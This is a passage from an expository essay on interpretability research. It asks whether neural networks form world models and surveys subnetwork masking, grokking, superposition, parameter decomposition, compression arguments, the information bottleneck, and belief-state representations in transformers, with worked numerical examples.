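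The surviving weights were concentrated in different layers for different tasks, with those for parts of speech in the lowest layers, those for dependencies higher, and those for names highest. In the copies with random layers, they were spread evenly. This is evidence of rough localisation, mostly for knowledge of grammar rather than of an environment. Recognising names comes closer to knowledge of an environment, because it depends partly on knowing what is a city and what is a company.

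### Removing one subroutine and sparing another

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) also deleted the subnetwork that a mask picks out, to test whether the full network relies on it. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In three, one shape lay inside another and touched it, while the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve this by matching whole pictures to a template, or by checking "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the answers. Lepori and colleagues call the second arrangement structural compositionality.

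To test whether the network checks "inside" and "touching" separately or only stores a template, they froze the trained network and learned a mask to isolate a subnetwork for "inside" alone. They then ran the subnetwork by itself and the full network with the subnetwork deleted. If the checks are separate, the subnetwork should detect pictures that fail on "inside" and miss those that fail on "touching", while the network without it should do the reverse. If the network only stores a template, accuracy should fall equally on both kinds of picture.

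The first half of the test was weak evidence. When Lepori and colleagues trained masks on a standard image network, ResNet-50, with random weights, they also found subnetworks that performed one check and not the other. This fits the earlier finding that masks can create abilities in untrained networks. But deleting those subnetworks reduced accuracy to chance on both checks, so only the deletion test distinguished trained networks from random ones.

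By that standard, the results were mixed. Each of three tasks combined two of three checks (inside, touching and number of shapes), giving six cases for ResNet-50. The deletion results differed significantly from the random control in three of them. In the task that combined number with touching, "touching" occupied a removable subnetwork, but "number" seemed to be spread more widely. For the pair described above, inside and touching, neither result differed from the control. A small version of BERT did better on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, or a word such as "herself" with the person it refers to. All four of its subroutines met the standard, and networks already trained on ordinary text gave more consistent results than those trained from scratch.

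Lepori and colleagues also checked whether repeated searches returned the same weights. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights shared by all the masks by the number that appeared in any of them. In one ResNet-50, the overlap among three masks for "inside" was at least 0.96 in every layer, while the overlap among three for "number" was between 0.13 and 0.52. The weights common to all three "inside" masks overlapped little with those common to the "number" masks (0.03 to 0.32). So the network had a fairly definite subnetwork for "inside", but several different sets of weights could work for "number".

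These computations operate on what the input shows directly. The pictures contain the shapes, so the network has no latent state to infer and no dynamics to learn. Lepori and colleagues also acknowledge that the subject is always the second word in the sentences, so a subnetwork could find the subject's number without any knowledge of grammatical subjects.

### Two subnetworks in competition

Subnetworks also appear in research on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but performs badly on new ones, then suddenly generalises after much more training. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on strings of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct answer was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network had to learn from 1,000 examples.

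At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues deleted neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as no prediction changed. The number of remaining neurons fell by orders of magnitude when the network grokked. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. These sizes suggest that the subnetworks use one of two solutions. In one, eight neurons each detect one of the eight possible combinations of three numbers that are each 1 or −1. The other, which Merrill and colleagues constructed, needs six neurons. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training never produced it.

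The neurons of the final subnetwork looked ordinary until shortly before the transition. Their weights then grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights decayed. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well.

"Memorising" does not fully describe what the dense subnetwork does. In a separate experiment on addition with a fixed modulus (as on a clock, where the count returns to zero), the network had a heuristic as well as a store of examples before grokking. Its accuracy on new problems was already above chance, and matched the share of test problems that one could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result among the training examples. On division, where swapping doesn't work, accuracy before grokking was near zero.

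In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested whether sparse structure explains the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. They trained a network on addition modulo 67, pruned it after it had generalised, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. When retrained, this subnetwork generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data. Subnetworks pruned from the full network before it had generalised did not generalise fully. Full networks with initial weights scaled down to match the subnetwork's weight norm generalised more slowly than the subnetwork, and so did networks pruned to the same sparsity by methods that choose which weights to remove before training.

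Minegishi and colleagues conclude that good structure, rather than small weights or sparsity, removes the delay. Their controls show that sparsity alone is not enough. But a mask taken from a successful network already contains information about the solution, so the speed of the second training run is weak evidence of what caused the first run to generalise. In another experiment, they pruned a network that had only memorised its training data. This raised its accuracy on new problems to 92% without changing any of the remaining weights. Pruning may have exposed a general solution already in the network, or it may have created one.

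Of these tasks, modular addition comes closest to an environment. Earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a transformer trained on it turns each number into angles and combines them with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

If we treat a as the position of a clock hand, b as a number of steps, and the sum as the next position, the network encodes a rule for the next state given a state and an action. But it receives both numbers directly and is trained to do exactly this calculation. The result shows that a sparse subnetwork can implement dynamics, but not whether a network would learn them when it could predict the data in other ways.

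### Superposition

So far, "the subnetwork for X" has meant a set of weights or neurons that one can keep or delete. Superposition makes that phrase ambiguous because features share neurons. The network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across them.

A toy network that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* has to pass five inputs through two neurons and reconstruct them on the other side. Its output is max(0, WᵀWx + b). Training often arranges the five columns of W like the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Suppose each column has length 1. If only the first input is on, with value 1, the five scores WᵀWx are

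1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

Setting every entry of b to −0.31 removes every output but the first, so the network recovers the right feature at reduced strength. But if the first and third inputs are on together, the scores before adding b are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the only output left is the second, whose input was off. The scheme works only because the features rarely occur together.

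Neither neuron is dedicated to one of the five features, so no subset of neurons stores just the first feature. A mask over individual weights still works, because each column of W applies to only one input. Such a mask fails in a second toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons and receives its inputs as random mixtures. There, each weight contributes to many functions. Deleting a weight damages all of those functions, and keeping it retains parts of functions the mask was meant to exclude. A small mask may then compute X roughly and a larger one may compute X well along with much else, and nothing in the network makes either one *the* subnetwork for X.

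*NeuroSurgeon* (2023), which introduces software for finding subnetworks, shows that the masks for two subnetworks of a small transformer overlap almost entirely in part of the first layer. Such overlap does not by itself demonstrate superposition, since two functions might also share weights because both need the same early computation.

### Splitting weights instead of selecting them

If two functions share a weight of 0.7, a mask must assign the whole weight to one, both or neither. Splitting the weight into 0.5 + 0.2 would instead give each function its own part. Braun and colleagues apply this idea to the whole network in attribution-based parameter decomposition. They look for components, each a full set of weights, that add up to the original network. Only a few components should be necessary for any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

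Braun and colleagues contend that if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue with a single mechanism, one direction in the space of all its weights implements that mechanism, even if the neurons involved lie in several layers. Removing that direction should change the network's output only when the input requires the fact. This example clearly explains what it would mean to locate knowledge about the world in a network, but it is an illustration that they did not test.

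The method was tested on toy networks with known mechanisms. In a network with five inputs and two neurons, it recovered the five columns of the weight matrix W. The recovered columns pointed in nearly perfect directions but were on average about 11% too short. In a network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function. It separated the functions less cleanly when they were spread across two layers.

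The method was too expensive for larger networks, because each component is as large as the network itself. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into simpler pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where each piece is the product of one column of numbers and one row. A small additional network predicts how necessary piece c is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes g towards zero. A piece with g = 0 must therefore be removable wholly or partly, in combination with any other unnecessary pieces. Removing all of them at once would be too easy a test, because two pieces with opposite effects could cancel and seem unnecessary when each one matters.

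This version also recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some that the earlier method had failed to find. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduced a further version that tries random removals and also searches for the most damaging ones. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and obtained 9,972 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token.

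Those pieces account for the model less well under harder tests. The original model's loss was 2.71. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised it to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. A 20-step search for harmful removals among the supposedly unnecessary pieces changed the predictions moderately, by 0.83 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A 160-step search changed them by 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but they accept that the decomposition isn't robust to one of 160 steps.

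They also traced the pieces behind two behaviours, choosing a gendered pronoun and closing a bracket, and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. Closing a bracket correctly can require a record of which brackets are open, which is a rudimentary kind of state. But this state describes only the text, which the model sees in full, and a heuristic about nearby symbols would handle many cases.

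### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also discourage superposition during training. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned each network to the smallest circuit (a set of connected units) that still performed the task. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers with a similar loss. Deleting a circuit's units from the full network severely impaired performance on the task, so the network depended on them.

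*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a smaller unit, the single weight. The researchers could explain the individual roles of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not of those in the dense transformers they tested for comparison.

"The subnetwork for X" has a much clearer meaning in these networks, but only because their designers imposed the sparsity, so they are weak evidence that an ordinary network keeps its knowledge in separable parts. Gao and colleagues have begun to connect sparse networks to ordinary ones by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. The circuits they measured carry out simple behaviours, so this work too is about computation rather than a model of an environment.

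### Why a world model would be hard to isolate this way

Neither of the 2026 papers isolates a subnetwork that tracks a latent state. A network trained on the board game Othello would be a natural test case, since probes can recover the board state from its activations. One could train a mask to find a subnetwork that preserves the probe's output, delete that subnetwork, and check whether the activations lose the board state but keep unrelated information.

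The difficulty is finding an unrelated ability to check after removing a subnetwork. Lepori and colleagues could remove "touching" and check "number" because neither depends on the other. But if a network uses the board for every prediction, removing the part that tracks it should damage every prediction, and so would removing an essential part that has nothing to do with the board. Parameter decomposition has a similar limitation, because it favours pieces that are needed for only a few inputs. A rule for updating the board would be needed at every move, so the method might split it into rules for particular squares or situations. The result could look like a bag of heuristics even if the pieces together formed a complete model of the game.

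## Does compression force a network to model what generates its data?

According to the argument from compression, training should favour a model of the environment over an equally accurate set of heuristics because the shortest description of rich data should include such a model. The argument from selection lacked a reason for this preference.

### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The total number of bits for the text is the model's next-token prediction loss summed over its tokens, apart from the base of the logarithm, so anything that lowers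 the loss on a text also shortens its code.

Arithmetic coding comes within two bits of this length for the whole text. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. If the model gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and the text begins with B, the sender keeps the upper half, from 0.5 to 1. If the model then gives A a probability of 3/4 and the next token is A, the sender keeps the lower three quarters of that half, from 0.5 to 0.875. The width of the interval is the product of the probabilities so far (here 3/8). At the end, the sender transmits a number inside the final interval, which takes about −log₂ w bits for an interval of width w. The receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way, and reads each token from where the number falls.

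In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used this method with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, but it also compressed fragments of photographs to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

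Good compression alone is weak evidence of a world model, because exploiting any regularity in the data shortens the code. A compressor can also be used as a predictor, and Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to continue an image. Gzip mainly exploits repeated strings and has no representation of what the image shows.

### The shortest description of a table of distances

A table of distances between 1,000 cities shows why a compressed description might contain a world model. The table has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 entries. At 14 bits each, enough to give any distance on Earth to within about a kilometre, it takes up about 7 million bits. But if each city has a latitude φ and a longitude λ, the distance between two cities on a sphere of radius R is

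d = R · arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂)).

The 2,000 coordinates take about 28,000 bits. With the formula, they reproduce the table, apart from small rounding errors, in about 1/250 of the space. The shortest description of the table therefore includes a map, even though the table lists only distances.

The saving depends on the amount of data. Five cities have ten distances and ten coordinates, so a map of them saves nothing. If the formula for calculating distances from coordinates takes 2,000 bits, the map is the shorter description only for 20 or more cities. With fewer cities, a perfect compressor would store the table of distances.

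The data also limit which map the compressor can recover. Rotating all the cities around the globe together, or replacing the map with its mirror image, leaves every distance unchanged. The true latitudes therefore describe the data no better than infinitely many rotated versions of them.

### The length of the model

The comparison between the map and the table uses a two-part code. To describe data D with the help of a model M, one writes down the model and then whatever the model fails to predict:

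total length = L(M) + L(D | M).

The full table of distances takes 7 million bits, all in the first part, while the map takes 28,000 bits and a formula there, with only small corrections in the second part.

For a network, the first part, its weights, can be enormous. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues added this to the size of the compressed Wikipedia text, the total was 140 times the size of the original. With a network of 3.2 million weights, the total was 17.7% of the original. They found that each dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bits than they save.

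A prequential code describes the data without sending the network's weights. The sender trains the network on the data while transmitting them, and the receiver reproduces the weights by repeating the same training on the data received so far. The total length is the size of the training program plus the network's loss on each example, measured before it trains on that example. A huge network can therefore provide a short description if it learns quickly.

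Under either accounting, the ordinary training loss on a fixed dataset contains only the second part, L(D | M). A network that stored the table of distances could have the same loss as one that stored the map. The argument from compression therefore also depends on the premise that training favours functions with short descriptions.

An ideal predictor is biased toward short programs by construction. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed mixing the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). The mixture gives any data x a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x), where q(x) is the probability that q gives x. Taking logarithms, the mixture's code for x is at most ℓ(q) bits longer than the code based on q. If a 30,000-bit program describes the process behind the data, the mixture's code is at most 30,000 bits longer than that program's, however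 long the data become. No computer can run this predictor, and the guarantee covers only its predictions. Whether gradient descent has a similar bias is an empirical question.

### Do networks favour simple functions?

One source of simplicity bias is that many settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complex ones. For example, consider a single neuron that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. There are 16 possible functions of two inputs, and only two of them give the same answer every time. But if w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the neuron computes one of those two constant functions about 55% of the time. It never computes "exactly one input is 1", which requires more than one neuron.

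*Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) recounts how Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found a similar bias in whole networks. When they gave untrained networks random weights, the networks tended to compute simple functions of their yes-or-no inputs. They argued that this is why trained networks generalise well, since the regularities in real data also tend to be simple. Applying the result to trained networks requires assuming that gradient descent reaches functions roughly in proportion to how many weight settings compute them.

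*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a bias towards simplicity helps only if the data are simple in a similar sense, and that it probably makes generalisation worse on more random data. What counts as simple also depends on the design of the network. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), Damien Teney and colleagues traced the bias to the standard activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and found that it suits image classification but not data in tables. The same paper points out that classical learning theory has a proof linking generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas recent explanations appeal to the simplicity of an individual model, for which nobody has a comparable proof.

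A rule that is short to write down can also be hard for a network to learn. The rule "multiply the numbers at positions 3, 17 and 29" is very short, but the networks in the grokking experiments learned a rule of this kind only long after they had fitted their training examples. Other researchers define simplicity as low degree, which is important for the argument from task diversity.

In many settings, networks have a simplicity bias, which favours functions that a given network can express easily. This bias favours a world model only when the world model is one of those functions. A set of heuristics can also be short, and on a limited dataset it may be shorter than a complete model.

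### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues developed, uses the word "compression" in another sense. Here the network compresses each input rather than the dataset. Let X be the input, Y the desired output and T the representation at some layer. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A shortens the best code for B. The objective is to minimise

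I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

which means keeping as little information about the input as possible while keeping what predicts the output. The constant β sets how much a bit about the output is worth.

Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 7, each equally likely, and Y is whether X is even. Storing X in full keeps three bits about X and one about Y, for a score of 3 − β. Storing only whether X is even scores 1 − β, and storing nothing scores 0. Lower scores are better, so for any β above 1, the best representation keeps one bit and discards the other two. If the network must instead output all three binary digits of X, storing X in full scores 3 − 3β, which is the best possible score for any β above 1.

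Compression therefore keeps only the facts about the world that help with the task. A network with a narrow task, such as separating cats from dogs, does better under this objective if it discards information about the weather in the photograph. The pruned game-playing agents similarly lost their connections to inputs that did not affect the reward. A network that predicts all kinds of text gains far more from keeping information, because almost any fact helps predict some later token.

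In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that ordinary training produces this compression. They estimated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) throughout training and reported two phases. Both rose during the fitting phase. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), I(X;T) then fell during a much longer compression phase, and they argued that this fall improved generalisation. The claim was surprising because the training loss has no term that rewards compression.

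Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed it in 2018. They found compression with activation functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh, but generally not with the more common ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. They also found networks that generalised without compressing. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) reports experiments in which fitting and compression happened in parallel rather than one after the other.

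Part of the problem is measuring I(X;T). A network without randomness usually gives every input slightly different activations, so strictly speaking it loses no information. Researchers therefore sort activations into bins before estimating the information. The tanh function turns 2, 3 and 4 into 0.964, 0.995 and 0.999, which all fall into the same bin when bins are 0.1 wide. As the weights grow during training, more inputs share a bin and the estimate falls. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) cites several works that attribute the two phases to this effect.

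Later results mostly go against the original claim. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. *The learning phases in NN* cites a review by Bernhard Geiger that leans against compression, and an analysis that found compression consistently only in the output layer. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) calls the evidence inconsistent, and *Learning in PINNs* (2024) says the debate is ongoing. But *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the critics' results rule out only a universal compression phase, so some networks may still compress their inputs.

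The claim that training generally has a separate compression phase has not held up. This barely weakens the case for world models, which depends on compressing the data rather than the input. The theory is more useful for showing that a representation needs to keep only the information that predicts the output. Researchers can state exactly what that information is for a network that predicts a long sequence.

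### What an ideal predictor keeps

A hidden Markov model is a process with hidden states. At each step, it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. From S₀ it emits 0 and moves to S₁. From S₁ it emits 1 and moves to S_R. From S_R it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀.

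An observer who sees only the tokens may not be able to tell which state the process is in. The best the observer can do is to keep a probability for each state, a list of numbers known as a belief state. Let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving to state j when the process is in state i. After the token x, a belief η becomes

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

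where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose all three states are equally likely at first and the first token is 1. S₀ never emits 1, so the process must have started in S₁ or S_R. S₁ always emits 1 and S_R emits it half the time, so S₁ is twice as likely to have been the starting state. The process moves from S₁ to S_R and from S_R to S₀, so it is now in S_R with probability 2/3 and in S₀ with probability 1/3.

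| Tokens so far | Probability of S₀ | Probability of S₁ | Probability of S_R | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first, third and fourth rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. After 0, 1, the next token is random and the one after it is certain to be 0. After 1, 0, the next token reveals which state the process was in. A network that kept only its current prediction would lose the difference between these cases and predict worse one step later. Training on the next token alone can therefore reward a network for keeping information about later tokens.

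A belief state is a world model in the "readable state" sense, except that it contains probabilities for the latent state rather than the state itself. Updating it also requires the dynamics, because the update uses the transition probabilities in the matrices T^(x).

### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per position to predict the output of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for different token sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's final activations to the correct belief states, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal.

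The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't produced simply by projecting many dimensions onto two.

A linear probe on Mess3 cannot show whether the network represents belief states or next-token probabilities, because the two are linear functions of each other. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction, so the two can be distinguished. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The probe worked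 only on the activations of all layers together, because no single layer contained the whole belief state.

This is good evidence that training on the next token can produce information about the more distant future. Theory partly explains the result. A recurrent network, which carries a state from one token to the next, can predict perfectly only if that state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the whole future. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the same is true of transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. The belief state also doesn't have to be linearly readable. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief state linearly.

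Two later papers from overlapping groups examined how networks form these representations. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues reported that attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer, carry out an approximate version of the update rule. The researchers could predict the attention pattern from theory. This is evidence about how the network computes its updates, which the 2024 experiments had not tested directly.

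Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes so that each token encoded the outputs of all five. Each process needs a belief vector with three entries. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's activations fell to about 10. The combined representation would have needed 135 to capture the same share. Even when the processes influenced one another, so that separate tracking lost accuracy, networks first learned to track them separately and added dimensions later. This is direct evidence for the premise about short descriptions, at least in small networks and if length is measured in dimensions.

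### Is it the process that generated the data?

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, so no one can tell from the sequences which model produced them. Shai and colleagues (2024) expect networks to learn the belief states of the smallest of these models.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) supports this with processes that can be described in fewer dimensions if their hidden states follow the mathematics of quantum theory, or a generalisation of it, instead of ordinary probability. Networks of several designs, trained on data from such processes, represented the lower-dimensional version. They had found the smallest state sufficient for prediction, not anything quantum about the source of the data, and that state need not resemble the mechanism that produced the tokens.

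### Does the network use these beliefs?

The 2024 experiments read the belief states but did not change them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to steer the same Mess3 network from one belief to another. Steering with the ordinary probe had virtually no effect on the output, even though that probe recovers the fractal almost perfectly.

They explain this with a formula for the weight that a linear probe puts on each main direction of variation in the activations:

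w = c / (v + λ/n).

Here c is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, v is their variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe has λ = 0, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary, with c = v = 0.0001, gets the same weight of 1 as a major direction with c = v = 1. Setting λ/n to 0.01 reduces the first weight to about 0.01 and the second only to 0.99. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held more than 91% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

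A probe with a suitable penalty recovered a visibly distorted triangle, with an error about 40 times larger, but steering with this probe moved the predictions mostly as the theory required. The network does use a representation related to the belief state, but some of the original picture's accuracy came from information that has little effect on the output. Beliefs can't be distinguished from next-token probabilities in Mess3, so the successful steering doesn't show which of the two the network represents.

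*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) poses a harder challenge. It trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and compared them with untrained copies. Probes recovered the belief states about equally well from both, and a probe given the last four tokens directly did as well or better. In these processes, recent tokens alone nearly determine the belief, so a probe can recover it from random layers that preserve those tokens.

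X then grouped the activations into four clusters and checked whether movement between clusters matched the true transition probabilities. Training improved the match only when the tokens gave a moderate amount of information about the hidden state. With very informative tokens, the untrained network did about as well as the trained one, and with uninformative tokens, neither network did better than chance. For Mess3, the fractal appeared gradually in the 2024 experiments, which suggests that training produced at least part of the representation.

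### From toy processes to language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, without training them on such data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the next-token probabilities alone could not explain this accuracy.

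Replacing one belief with another in the later layers moved the predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the whole effect might come from the part of the belief that determines the next token. The model they studied most closely was also less accurate than the probe results suggest, typically predicting about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also found that probes could read belief states in language models, but in early layers the places where this worked differed from those where changing the belief states affected the output.

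These sequences of letters don't look like text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while he pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was a latent state that he controlled. He arranged the eight directions in a ring, and the state usually stayed the same from one token to the next and otherwise moved to a neighbour. He then trained a small transformer from scratch on the resulting 102 million tokens.

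A probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. On the same documents, the R² was 0.41 for a network trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the accuracy therefore came from recognising the eight styles, and the difference of 0.08 plausibly reflects the dynamics. Before the first change of state, when knowing the ring doesn't help, probing worked equally well on both networks. The first network's representations of the states also showed a trace of the ring, since the true order fitted its activations best out of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight states on a ring.

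### How strong the pressure is

Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a complete belief state for natural language or a realistic board game would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network must therefore leave some information out, and some omissions raise the training loss more than others. Suppose knowing a fact saves three bits, but only on one token in a million. Leaving it out raises the average loss by 0.000003 bits per token, so training exerts almost no pressure to keep it. Leaving out a fact that saves a tenth of a bit on every token raises the loss more than 30,000 times as much.

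Modelling a part of the world therefore improves compression in proportion to how often that part affects the data. A network can come close to the best possible average loss with a model that is accurate in common situations but wrong or missing in rare ones. This is one way an accurate predictor can fail a test of coherence.

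## Do many tasks push a network towards one shared model?

The argument from task diversity is that one model of an environment can replace separate shortcuts for each task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) calls a version of this argument the multitask scaling hypothesis. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call a similar idea the contravariance principle.

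A network that must identify which of two cities is further north needs only the order of the cities by latitude. If it must also identify which is further east, it needs their order by longitude too. If it must also calculate the distance between them, the two orders are not enough, and it needs something equivalent to a map.

Adding a task doesn't always rule out more representations. Any representation that lets a network answer "Which city is further north?" also lets it answer "Which city is further south?", so adding the second question rules out nothing. Tasks alone also can't narrow the possibilities to a single representation, because a reversibly scrambled map holds the same information as the original, and later layers could unscramble it for each task. Huh and colleagues therefore also hypothesise that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation,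 and that simplicity bias steers them towards the simplest one that works.

As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 trained vision models, measuring how often two models agreed on which images were most similar to a given image. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models about which captions and pictures belonged near each other, although the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score reflects strong agreement with noise or weak agreement. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the number of tasks, since the models differed in design, training objective and data.

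### The cost of a shared representation

In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) turn the argument into theorems. They write all data as strings of 1s and −1s. The latent state z is a list of d such numbers, and the network receives x = ψ(z), where ψ is a reversible function. They say a representation Φ has learned the world model if Φ(x) equals z up to some simple change, such as reordering its entries. The theorems are about whether the state can be read from the representation, and they do not cover how the state changes over time.

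As with hidden Markov models, the data usually fit many different latent states equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. For example, suppose the latent state is a pair of independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. Rotating every pair by 30° gives new pairs with exactly the same distribution. A process that starts from the new pairs, rotates them back and then applies ψ produces the same data, so the data can't be used to tell which pairs are the original ones. The same argument applies to other continuous distributions if one first transforms them into normal ones.

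Zhang and colleagues reply that two solutions can fit the data equally well and still differ in complexity, which they measure by degree. Any function of variables that are 1 or −1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. For example, 3x₁ − x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. The degree of a function with several outputs is the sum of the outputs' degrees. A solution that first computes Φ and then applies g has complexity deg(Φ) + deg(g).

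For a single task, they prove that the most efficient direct solution never needs more resources than one that goes through a representation. A direct solution needs only the products that occur in the task, while a full representation of the state may include others that the task never uses.

With n tasks, the direct solutions start from the raw input each time, while the shared representation has to be paid for only once. Let sᵢ be the saving on task i, meaning how much its degree falls when it starts from Φ instead of x. Then

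total direct cost − total shared cost ≥ s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − d².

Φ has d outputs of degree at most d each, so it adds at most d² to the total degree. The shared representation is therefore guaranteed to give a lower total once it reduces the tasks' combined degree by more than d². If d = 10 and each task's degree falls by 5, 20 tasks give a reduction of exactly 100, so the guarantee begins at 21 tasks.

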